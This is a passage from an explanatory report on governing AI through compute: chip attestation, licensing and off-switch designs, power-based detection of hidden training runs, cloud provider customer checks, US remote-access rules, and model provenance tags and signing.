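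3. The protected area loads a program and calculates a hash of it.
4. The chip signs a report containing the hash.
5. Someone elsewhere checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

A developer could use this method to prove that it had run a particular safety test on a model without showing anyone the weights. But Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the chip's owner can still run different software outside the protected environment. The environment restricts the owner only if the owner needs the proof to get something else. For example, a regulator could refuse to renew a licence without the proof, or a developer could send the key to an encrypted model only to machines that passed the check.

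Nvidia has built trusted execution environments into its chips since the H100, mainly to keep customers' data private on rented machines. In 2025 the technology worked only on single servers, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of chips. That may be changing, since VentureBeat reports that Nvidia and AMD are building encryption and attestation for whole racks of servers, though the companies' claims still have to be proven in production. Security is a harder problem, because researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's SGX, an earlier trusted execution environment, and suppliers generally don't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

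### A second processor in charge

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a system with two main parts, a "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip and a tamper-proof enclosure around both. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor inside the enclosure.
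2. All data and instructions going into or out of the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor.
3. The guarantee processor checks the work against a set of rules, such as a maximum number of operations for one training run.
4. It signs a statement that the work followed the rules. If its operators have also given it the power to enforce them, it can block work that doesn't.
5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys. The circuit can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.
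6. The guarantee processor has to receive an authorised update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, or it stops the chip from working.

The updates would let regulators change the rules without replacing the hardware. Guarantee processors could also combine their records, so that a developer could prove it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. The processors could encrypt a model's weights so that only other approved machines could run it.

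Similar enclosures already exist for smaller devices. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment. But AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce much more heat. According to a recruitment notice by jonathan h on the LessWrong forum, a start-up called TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. Petrie and Aarne also mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors a chip's power use, but this is only a small part of the design.

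### Three ways to count operations

Licences and limits on training both require a reliable way to measure a chip's use. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, memory use and communication with other chips, and a regulator could adapt them for this purpose. Ansari compares this option with the guarantee processor and with a third design, which would spread thousands of tiny off-switches across the chip.

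*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes off-switches that would each control a small but essential function of a chip, such as directing data to the right part of it. Each off-switch's allowance would be zero when the chip was turned on. The off-switch would generate a random number, which the owner would send to the authority that issues licences. The authority would sign a licence for that number, and the off-switch would check the licence before increasing its allowance. Each new licence would need a new random number, so the owner couldn't reuse an old licence.

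The advantage is redundancy. An attacker normally has to succeed only once, but here they would have to disable most of the off-switches without damaging the functions those switches control.

The off-switches would also take up little space. Petrie estimates that the cryptographic circuit in each one needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which he rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand off-switches would therefore need 400 million transistors. That is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100, and about the same share of the chip's area if the transistors are of average size.

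Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per off-switch is too few once designers add protection against physical attacks. But even if each one needed four times as many, the off-switches would take up only 2% of the chip. The extra design work and power use may be bigger obstacles than the space.

| Design | How it counts | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed off-switches | Thousands of small circuits each keep an allowance | An attacker has to defeat most of them | They are exposed across the chip, with no enclosure around them |
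| One guarded processor | A separate processor monitors everything entering and leaving the chip | Designers can concentrate protection in one place | One successful attack defeats it, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip |
| Reused performance counters | Firmware reads counters that are already on the chip | Cheapest and quickest to introduce | Engineers made them for debugging, not to resist tampering |

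Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies are likely to cooperate, and the guarded processor for international agreements. Using the counters seems reasonable for checking the records of companies that mostly follow the law, but they are the only cheap option and offer the least protection against a hostile owner.

### What exists so far

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, covers 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. Seven monitor what chips are doing, six verify claims about them, and seven enforce rules. Ansari gives each a readiness rating:

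- "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or product exists.
- "Near-term" means that it needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype.
- "Speculative" means that it is only a concept.

Most of the mechanisms ready now are administrative, such as export rules, inspections and cloud companies' records. Mechanisms that would let a chip enforce limits by itself are much less advanced.

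| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Requires R&D | A similar commercial product from Intel, and a firmware design for AI chips |
| Fixed set | Speculative | Proposals only |
| Trusted execution environment that proves what a chip ran | Requires R&D | Commercial products that protect customers' data |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Requires R&D | A partial prototype, and enclosures for smaller devices |
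| On-chip counting for regulators | Requires R&D | Ordinary performance counters, and designs for secure ones |
| Distributed off-switches | Requires R&D | A detailed design |

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a chip company could produce a basic version of offline licensing in three months and a more reliable one in six. Ansari's rating is more cautious partly because it is for a system that must withstand determined attackers. Petrie also assumed that a chip company would decide to do the work. In July 2026 Ma and colleagues noted that enforcement mechanisms in particular were still largely policy proposals.

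Hardware changes would take much longer. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the technology secure enough. Ansari adds four years for the new chips to become widespread, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. If companies started in December 2026, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in training the best models. By their figures, the fastest programme starting now would take until 2030, though they had hoped to have flexHEGs ready by 2027.

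Most of the 2026 research tests individual parts of these systems. Besides the throttling simulations, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) describes experiments on a real A100. The researchers measured how much energy the chip used per operation while changing one factor at a time. They also added a "covert dose" of extra work to the declared work to see whether a power meter could reveal it.

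The energy a chip uses per operation varies, so an owner could hide some computing from a power meter. If a given amount of electricity could run anywhere from 100 to 120 units of computing, an owner who declared 100 could run another 20 without using more power than expected. A power meter is harder to fool than software, but it can only limit hidden work to within that margin. The experiments also used a single chip, while a real inspector would have to monitor thousands.

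### What a chip can't know about misuse

These limits would be most useful against a large, unauthorised training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 might manage about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about 29 days to reach that total. If each chip needed a new licence every week, the owner would have to obtain about 50,000. A smuggler couldn't request them without revealing the chips, and a regulator would have several chances to question a legal owner.

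Most misuse needs far less computing. A model with 10 billion parameters takes roughly 10¹³ operations to write a one-page letter. A fraudster could generate 10,000 scam letters with about 10¹⁷ operations, a hundred-millionth of the amount in the training example. No practical limit could block the letters without also blocking almost everything else people do with AI.

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, according to research that Ansari cites. Even at 1%, a company with 100 licensed chips could fine-tune the model in the example within a month. The company's licences would look the same whether it was improving the model's French or training the model to stop refusing requests.

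More precise meters wouldn't solve this problem, because the difference between use and misuse often depends on facts outside the computation. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip can't detect whether someone looking for a computer system's weaknesses means to repair or exploit them. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents with licensed chips, therefore has the hardware enforce a computing budget and leaves people to decide whether an agent has caused harm and whether to renew its licence.

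Tying a model's weights to approved machines is more promising. If the weights only worked inside approved enclosures, a thief who copied them couldn't run the model or remove its safeguards. A developer could also let customers run a closed model in their own data centres without giving them an unprotected copy. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) already calls for comprehensive tamper protection on the AI chips that handle a developer's most sensitive weights, because the data can't stay encrypted while the chip processes it.

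But this protection only applies to models that never leave approved machines, so it doesn't cover open-weight models that people have already downloaded. An authorised customer could still misuse a protected model, although its safeguards would remain in place. So the main benefit would be protecting the most capable closed models from theft, which could be very valuable if those models had abilities that open models lacked.

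### When the owner attacks the chip

A chip that restricts its owner has an unusual security problem, because the attacker can keep it for months and study it in private. Ansari divides possible attackers into three groups:

- Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly look for flaws in the software. Existing protections, such as signed firmware, could stop many of them.
- Well-funded groups outside government could also attack some of the hardware physically.
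- States could study chips in specialist laboratories. They could also interfere with the design or manufacturing process, which might give them a weakness in every chip of that type.

The usual reply is that physical attacks are slow and hard to repeat. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so an attack that needs days of expert work on each one would be extremely expensive. Petrie's off-switches are meant to protect groups of at least 10,000 chips against a secret project with a budget of $1 billion, so they can succeed even if some chips are compromised. This argument is convincing for attacks that have to be repeated on each chip, but much weaker for software flaws. An attacker who finds such a flaw may be able to use it on every chip with the same firmware, which is why flexHEGs would require regular updates.

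Ansari argues that regulators should aim for tamper-evident chips rather than completely tamper-proof ones. An attacker can still break into a tamper-evident chip, but the attack leaves marks that an inspector can find. CNAS considers tamper evidence a relatively feasible next step, and sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Some older seals weren't secure, but it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of the chips in a data centre without anyone noticing.

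Tamper evidence only works if someone inspects the chips and can punish the owner. That would be realistic for a cloud company in Germany or a data centre covered by a treaty, but not for a smuggled cluster in a secret location or a government that no longer cared whether others knew it had broken an agreement. In those cases, the chip would have to disable itself before the tampering succeeded, which is much harder. Tamper evidence is therefore well suited to keeping legitimate owners honest, but not to stopping the people most likely to defy the rules.

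### Chips outside the system

New restrictions would not cover most existing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

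Firmware updates could add licensing to some chips that companies have already sold. Petrie suggests that governments could require the updates, or that manufacturers could make them a condition of the warranty. Owners who wanted to buy more chips would have a good reason to accept the updates, but smugglers wouldn't. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a large share of the world's computing power will remain outside any such system for a substantial period.

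The problem would shrink as the old chips became outdated. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for training the best models 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor is launched. But those chips could still run or fine-tune smaller models, so they would remain useful for ordinary misuse long after that.

American rules also can't put licence checks into chips that China designs and makes itself. Sources cited by Ansari disagree about how quickly those chips are catching up. One calls China's chip manufacturing "generations behind" in important areas, while another describes some Chinese chips as close to recent Western designs. Hardware controls are possible because advanced manufacturing is concentrated in a few countries. Ansari thinks this concentration could weaken significantly by about 2032, around when the fastest hardware programme would be finished,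 or by 2036 on a more optimistic view. Strict controls might speed up the change by giving Chinese buyers another reason to choose local products.

An agreement with China could cover Chinese chips, but each side would have to trust hardware that the other might have secretly altered. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring the cables instead. Devices at the edge of a data centre would record a hash of all the information going in and out. An auditor could later choose hashes at random and ask the operator to show, in a secure facility, that they matched its declared work. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96.

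This method would work with any make of chip, and the researchers think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. However, it is still only a design, and it would need physical monitoring of the site to make sure there were no hidden connections. It would make the results of secret work harder to get out of the data centre, but it would not prevent the work itself.

Even if every new chip had perfect controls, cheaper computing would gradually weaken them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into supervising known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. If a dangerous model took 10,000 chips to train today and that number halved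 every year, about 300 chips would be enough after five years, and they could fit in an ordinary building.

Regulators could respond by lowering the limit, but each reduction would affect more legitimate users. Ansari cites a warning that limits low enough to catch attacks using small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects. Hardware controls therefore seem best suited to delaying the spread of a new ability while it is still expensive. This could give developers of defences a head start, but only if the controls were already in place when the ability appeared.

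### Who holds the keys?

Whoever signs the licences could decide which companies, universities or countries may use advanced AI. *Resourced Authority* calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority". A government could use the key to punish a political opponent or pressure an ally, and anyone who stole it could unlock chips at will. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, chips that depended on it would eventually stop working permanently.

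Ansari sees politics as the main obstacle to remote disablement, because many countries wouldn't accept a system that let a foreign government turn off their data centres. The comparison with nuclear inspections doesn't hold for remote disablement, because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects countries with their consent and can't shut down a reactor remotely.

One solution Petrie suggests is to divide the power to sign between several independent organisations, which would have to cooperate. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. He thinks chip companies shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because they would have a conflict of interest. For flexHEGs, Petrie and colleagues propose requiring several major countries to approve any rule.

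The number of signatures a licence needs would affect how easily countries could approve or block a project. Suppose that five countries hold keys and a licence needs three signatures. Three countries would have to cooperate to approve a dangerous project, and three would have to withhold their signatures to shut down a legitimate one. Requiring all five signatures would make a dangerous project harder to approve, but it would also let any one country stop every chip by not signing. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype or worked out what should happen when one of the parties doesn't respond.

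Another option is to have the chips only produce evidence, without enforcing any limits. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give governments no new power to coerce people. The risk of surveillance would remain, since a regulator that could demand proof of one fact about a company's work could later demand others. And because the chips couldn't stop anyone, governments would have to rely on inspections, penalties and the companies that rent out the machines.

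## What can a cloud provider see and refuse?

A company that rents out AI chips can limit what people do with them without special hardware, because it owns the machines, bills customers for the time they use and can close an account at any point. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a cloud provider can cut off a customer halfway through a job, whereas a seller can't take back an exported chip.

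Rules for cloud providers could also reach many developers through a few companies. Most AI development uses rented chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and a handful of companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run most of the data centres outside China that can train large models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares these providers with banks and airlines, which governments already require to keep records, check identities and turn some customers away.

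### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud providers and read the privacy policies of a sample of large and small ones. They found that providers already collect most of what a regulator would need, without looking at anyone's code or data.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card number, internet address | Yes | Often |
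| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Readings for a group of machines | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the job would probably run slower |
| Readings for one machine | How busy its chips and memory are | Some do | Partly, but the job would probably run slower |
| The job itself | Code, training data | No, usually by design | Providers don't normally see it |

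A provider can rule out some uses from billing records alone. An H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations in an hour. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, or about 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, and the total would still be well below the threshold if the chips ran at their theoretical peak. The provider therefore knows that the customer didn't train a model above the threshold on those machines.

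When the total is large enough, the provider has to look at how the customer used the chips. The linked chips in a large training run are almost constantly busy and exchange very little data with the internet, whereas a chatbot service constantly receives requests and sends answers. Power use during training also rises and falls about once a second, because the chips use a lot of power to calculate and less to share their results.

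### How a classifier recognises training

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories. To build one for computing jobs, researchers or providers would:

1. Run jobs of known types and record readings such as power use.
2. Divide each recording into short periods and summarise them, for example by average power and how much it varied.
3. Train the classifier to match these summaries with the types of job.
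4. Give it readings from a new job, so that it can estimate the probability that the job is AI training.
5. Investigate if the probability is above a chosen level. A lower level catches more training but causes more false alarms.

Heim and colleagues and Ansari both cite a classifier with 95% accuracy as evidence that this works. The data came from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), who ran 3,430 jobs on an MIT supercomputer using ten neural-network architectures. They labelled the jobs by hand and recorded seven readings from each chip, including temperature, power and memory use. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on about 80% of the recordings and tested them on the rest. The best were right more than 95% of the time.

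But every job in the data was deep learning, so the classifiers only had to identify which network was running, not tell AI training from other work such as weather forecasting. The researchers also ran the jobs themselves and nobody tried to disguise them, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifiers would work on a customer who hides what they are running. The test may also have been too easy, because Weiss and colleagues seem to have divided the data by chip rather than by job, which means recordings from the same job could appear in both the training and test sets.

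Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report a much more relevant experiment in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 162 different jobs, including AI training, chatbots, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier for detecting training was 98.2% accurate, catching 98.9% of training jobs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others.

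They then spent five rounds trying to fool the classifier with 20 kinds of disguise, improving it each time. When they tested it on a kind of disguise it hadn't seen, it still caught at least 90% of the jobs for 15 of the 20 kinds. But on the hardest jobs, its accuracy was between 43% and 87%. The experiments also used at most eight chips at a time, far fewer than a large training run uses.

Even a small error rate can cause a lot of work. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, ten of which are undeclared training. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, it would probably catch all ten but also flag about 306 innocent jobs, so about 97% of its flags would be wrong. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest checking only customers who rent enough chips to train a leading model, asking them what they are doing and following up if the classifier's result doesn't match their answer.

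### Measuring power from outside

The readings in these experiments came from the chips' own software. A customer who rents a chip may not be able to falsify them, but the owner of the machine could, so an inspector who doesn't trust the provider would need a separate instrument.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a probe that measured the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200. A classifier used the measurements to separate training from other work with 97% accuracy. After the researchers trained it on disguised jobs, it caught at least 99% of training under three of the four new disguises they tried.

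Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector using only examples of permitted work. It found all 188 episodes of forbidden training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per chip, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need to combine the signals from many chips before acting.

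A single meter for the whole building would be much simpler. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. Over a full day, they detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found. In small training experiments, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing to produce an equally good model. But other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could also set off the detector, and nobody has yet tested it in a real data centre.

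In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected this kind of detection to be difficult against a well-resourced state. The newer results are more encouraging, mainly because they suggest that hiding a large training run is expensive. But a state might be willing to pay, and it could probably find better ways to hide the run than a few researchers could.

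### Checking who the customer is

A provider can't use a classifier to identify who is renting its chips. Egan and Heim propose know-your-customer checks based on those that banks use. The provider would verify the customer's company registration and directors, and find out who really owns or controls the company. The provider would also check those names against sanctions and export lists, ask what the computing was for, and find out whether the customer planned to rent it to somebody else.

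In 2023 Egan and Heim suggested starting the checks at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. This would exempt almost all ordinary customers. The provider would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours so it could check anyone approaching the threshold before they crossed it.

The provider would keep records of everyone it checked and report high-risk customers to the US Commerce Department. A company might count as high-risk if its funding was unclear or it had close links to a country of concern. The provider would have to refuse any customer that lacked a legally required licence. In less clear cases, it could ask for more information, and Heim and colleagues suggest it could also slow or suspend the job in the meantime.

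The banks' experience suggests that such checks need strong enforcement. Egan and Heim describe how American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reports rose sharply. Criminals still hide behind shell companies. Prevention is also expensive, and American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Checks on a few very large cloud customers should cost far less, but there is not yet a similar record to judge them by.

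### One job, three providers

Customers can also avoid a threshold by splitting a training run among several providers. Suppose that providers must report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶. It rents 10,000 H100s from each of three providers for about 116 days. Each provider handles 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 40% of the threshold, so none of them has to report the run.

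Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that a central body could detect this. Providers would report jobs well below the legal threshold, for example all those above 10²⁴ operations, and identify each customer by a code instead of a name. Each of the three parts is 40 times that size, so the central body would add them up and see that the company had passed the legal threshold. To keep every part below 10²⁴ operations, the company would have to split the job into more than 120 pieces.

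If the company used three shell companies instead, the codes wouldn't match unless the providers had identified the real owner. The central body could still look for data passing between the jobs, because the three groups of chips would have to exchange updates to the model. Large training jobs normally exchange little data with outside systems, so regular transfers would look suspicious.

This argument is theoretical, and it depends on reporting that is only partly in place. It would also fail if the parts of a model could train almost independently. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that newer methods have already made splitting up training much more feasible, and that this will be hard to detect unless providers share information. Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may restrict such sharing, so they want the government to publish guidance on what is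 allowed.

All the providers would also have to take part. If one of the three were in a country that didn't report, the central body would see only 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the company would still appear below the threshold.

### What the law requires

A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Commerce proposed detailed identity checks in early 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

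Since then, American lawmakers have concentrated on China's access to chips. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies had worked on the understanding that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips it wasn't allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control this remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026).

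In July, the law firm Freshfields described the bill as still moving through Congress (*Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). The bill isn't one of the three chip-export measures in this year's defence bill. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* also criticises the Senate version for defining cloud services too narrowly. Two House members introduced a separate bill in June, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

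Commerce acted before Congress did. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule to block Chinese AI companies and other restricted customers from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that calls it an interim rule, so Commerce may still change it. To obey the rule, providers will need to know who their customers are and who owns them.

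The rule's legal basis may be weak. When senators introduced their version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025, Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that Commerce had no authority to require a licence for remote access. If that is right, a company could challenge the rule in court, and passing the Act would settle the question. The rule's scope is also unclear. Rogelberg (2026) reported on 9 December, in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, that China still had a loophole through data centres in the United States, and that both the Biden and Trump administrations had allowed Chinese companies to use Nvidia hardware there.

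Other governments ask less of cloud providers. The EU's AI Act places its duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations on the developer, not the cloud provider. Large European data centres must report their energy use and data traffic, but these figures don't describe individual customers. The UK relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that China was also trying to introduce reporting requirements for AI firms and computing providers, but it is unclear what Chinese providers now have to report about large training jobs.

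### How much should the provider know?

Providers could detect misuse much more reliably if they read their customers' code, but few customers would accept routine inspections. A hospital might be using the chips to analyse patient records, and a start-up might be renting them from a company that also develops its own models. Some providers also offer trusted execution environments, which hide customers' data even from the provider.

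Chip-hours and power readings are a reasonable compromise because providers can collect them without opening anyone's files. But Weiss and colleagues' classifiers could tell which kind of neural network was running from readings such as temperature and memory use, and a competitor might find that information valuable. It would be safer for providers to keep the detailed readings and send regulators only totals, unless there were a specific reason to investigate.

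### Large jobs and small ones

These checks work best for finding organisations that need thousands of chips for months. A developer trying to train a dangerous model in secret would have to get past the identity checks, disguise the work and perhaps divide it among providers. Each step would add costs and chances for mistakes.

Mass automated misuse can be hard for a cloud provider to spot. A fraudster could write 10,000 scam letters in about four minutes on one H100. Even if each chip wrote at only a tenth of that speed, ten chips could produce 100 million letters in a month. The operation would look to the provider like a small chatbot business. One that used thousands of chips would be more noticeable, but the provider still couldn't tell from power readings whether it was writing scams or answering customers' questions.

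If the police trace an attack to a rented machine, the billing records can show who paid for the machine, unless the card was stolen.

Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller models that can help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, because a threshold low enough to include them would produce more information than anyone could use. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has no cloud provider to keep records or refuse service, so investigators may have only the model and its output to work from.

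## How is a model's origin recorded, and what does the record prove?

A model published online usually comes with some account of where it came from, called declared provenance. This can be anything from a one-line label to a cryptographic signature. The stronger forms are much harder to fake, but all of them depend on the publisher choosing to make a record.

### Tags, cards and lists of components

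The simplest record is the "base model" tag on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned model can use the tag to name the model they started from. The tag is optional, and nothing in it proves that the name is right.

A model card is a longer document that describes a model's uses, performance and risks. A hospital might learn from a good one that nobody had tested the model on children's scans. But publishers write cards in their own words, so software can't search or compare them as easily as tags.

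An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, including its training data, the model it builds on and the software it needs. ralphbean, a developer on the code-sharing site GitHub, distinguishes this list from a record of how the model was built and from a signature on the finished files. If a company learned that one of its datasets contained malicious examples, it could search its bills of materials for every model trained on that data.

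### The family trees of 1.86 million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied how people use these records on Hugging Face, which had 1.86 million models at the time. They built family trees by linking each model to any parent listed in its tags. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tuned versions and the rest are quantised, meaning their weights were compressed to run on smaller machines. Some family lines on the site are nearly 40 generations long.

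The study doesn't report what share of models have a declared parent, but the share can be roughly estimated from its figures. It found 191,072 fine-tuning links, and each model in the fine-tuning trees has at most one parent, so about 10% of all models were tagged as fine-tuned versions of another model. The study also compared licences across 320,065 parent–child links, which seem to include quantised models and other derivatives. If each of these links had a different child, about 17% of models would have a declared parent. Some of the remaining models are originals with no parent to declare. Others are derivatives whose makers left out the tag, and nobody can tell from the tags how many there are.

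The child model had a different licence from its parent in 15% of the links, or about 48,000 cases. Most changes went from restrictive or commercial licences towards more open ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids uses such as sexual chatbots and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. When a Gemma model's child had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. Some licences allow such changes, so not all of them break the parent's terms. But someone who downloads the child may never learn that the restrictions existed.

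About 67% of all models had a model card. Where both parent and child had one, the parent's was roughly twice as long, with an average difference of about 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models had cards whose wording suggested that software had written them automatically. A short card can be adequate if it links to the parent's, but an automatic template is unlikely to include changes someone has made to how the model behaves.

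Models with no declared relatives were far more likely to lack a model card, so the models with the least documentation are often those whose origin is unknown.

### How model signing works

Anyone can edit a tag or card on a copied model. A digital signature makes such changes detectable. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It works as follows:

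1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of each file in the model, including the weights and settings.
2. The software puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The publisher uploads the model. The manifest and signature go in a small separate file beside it, so the model itself doesn't change.
5. A user downloads everything and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.
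6. The user's software recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differ, verification fails.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. For the same reason, users should ideally verify a model both when they download it and just before they load it.

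A toy example shows why one changed weight breaks verification. Suppose a model has four weights: 12, 7, 30 and 5. The publisher calculates a simple hash by multiplying the first weight by 31, adding the second weight and keeping the remainder after dividing by 1,009. The publisher then repeats these steps with the result and each remaining weight. The total goes from 12 to 379, 680 and finally 905, so the publisher lists 905 in the manifest and signs it.

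Suppose somebody changes the second weight from 7 to 8. The running total becomes 12, 380, 711 and 857. The user's software calculates 857 and rejects the file because the manifest lists 905. This toy hash has only 1,009 possible values, so a forger could quickly find other weights that gave 905. SHA-256, a hash that the OpenSSF format supports, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to search by trial and error.

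The table shows what the check would find in several situations.

| What happened | Do the files match the manifest? | Is the signature valid? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the model | Yes | Yes, from the publisher | Passes |
| Somebody changed a weight | No | Yes, from the publisher | Fails |
| Somebody changed a weight and the manifest | Yes | No | Fails |
| Somebody changed both and signed with their own key | Yes | Yes, from someone else | Fails if the user checks the signer's name |
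| The publisher signed a dangerous model | Yes | Yes, from the publisher | Passes |

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature is only useful if the user knows whose it should be. IBM therefore tells people who download its Granite models to check that the signature belongs to a particular IBM address. The OpenSSF format also accepts keys that no outside organisation has vouched for. A signature made with such a key shows that the key's holder signed the model, but not who the holder is.

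A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is safe, because the signing software never tests the model. It would produce an equally valid signature for a model stripped of its safeguards or one with a hidden backdoor. A publisher can add signed claims, such as a score on a safety test, but the signature proves only that the publisher made the claim. The Coalition for Secure AI expects users to stop trusting publishers who make false claims. Losing that trust would hurt a company like Nvidia, but not someone publishing from a new anonymous account.

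Attackers can also steal the private key or break into the signing system. The coalition cites the attack on SolarWinds, an American software company, in which thousands of organisations installed a malicious update that carried SolarWinds's valid signature. Sigstore, a signing service, reduces the risk from stolen keys by using certificates that soon expire. It also records signatures in a public log, where a company could notice one that it hadn't made.

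A basic signature also doesn't show which model another was made from. Each publisher would have to record that by signing a statement containing the hash of the parent model. Suppose a hospital verifies Granite, fine-tunes it and signs the result together with Granite's hash. A clinic that receives the hospital's model can then follow the chain back to IBM. The coalition sets out three levels of maturity. The first is a basic signature, the second adds such a chain, and the third adds signed details of how the developer trained the model, which software can check against an organisation's rules. The chain has a gap wherever a publisher leaves out the statement, and the hospital's signature doesn't prove that it started from Granite.

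### Who signs models today?

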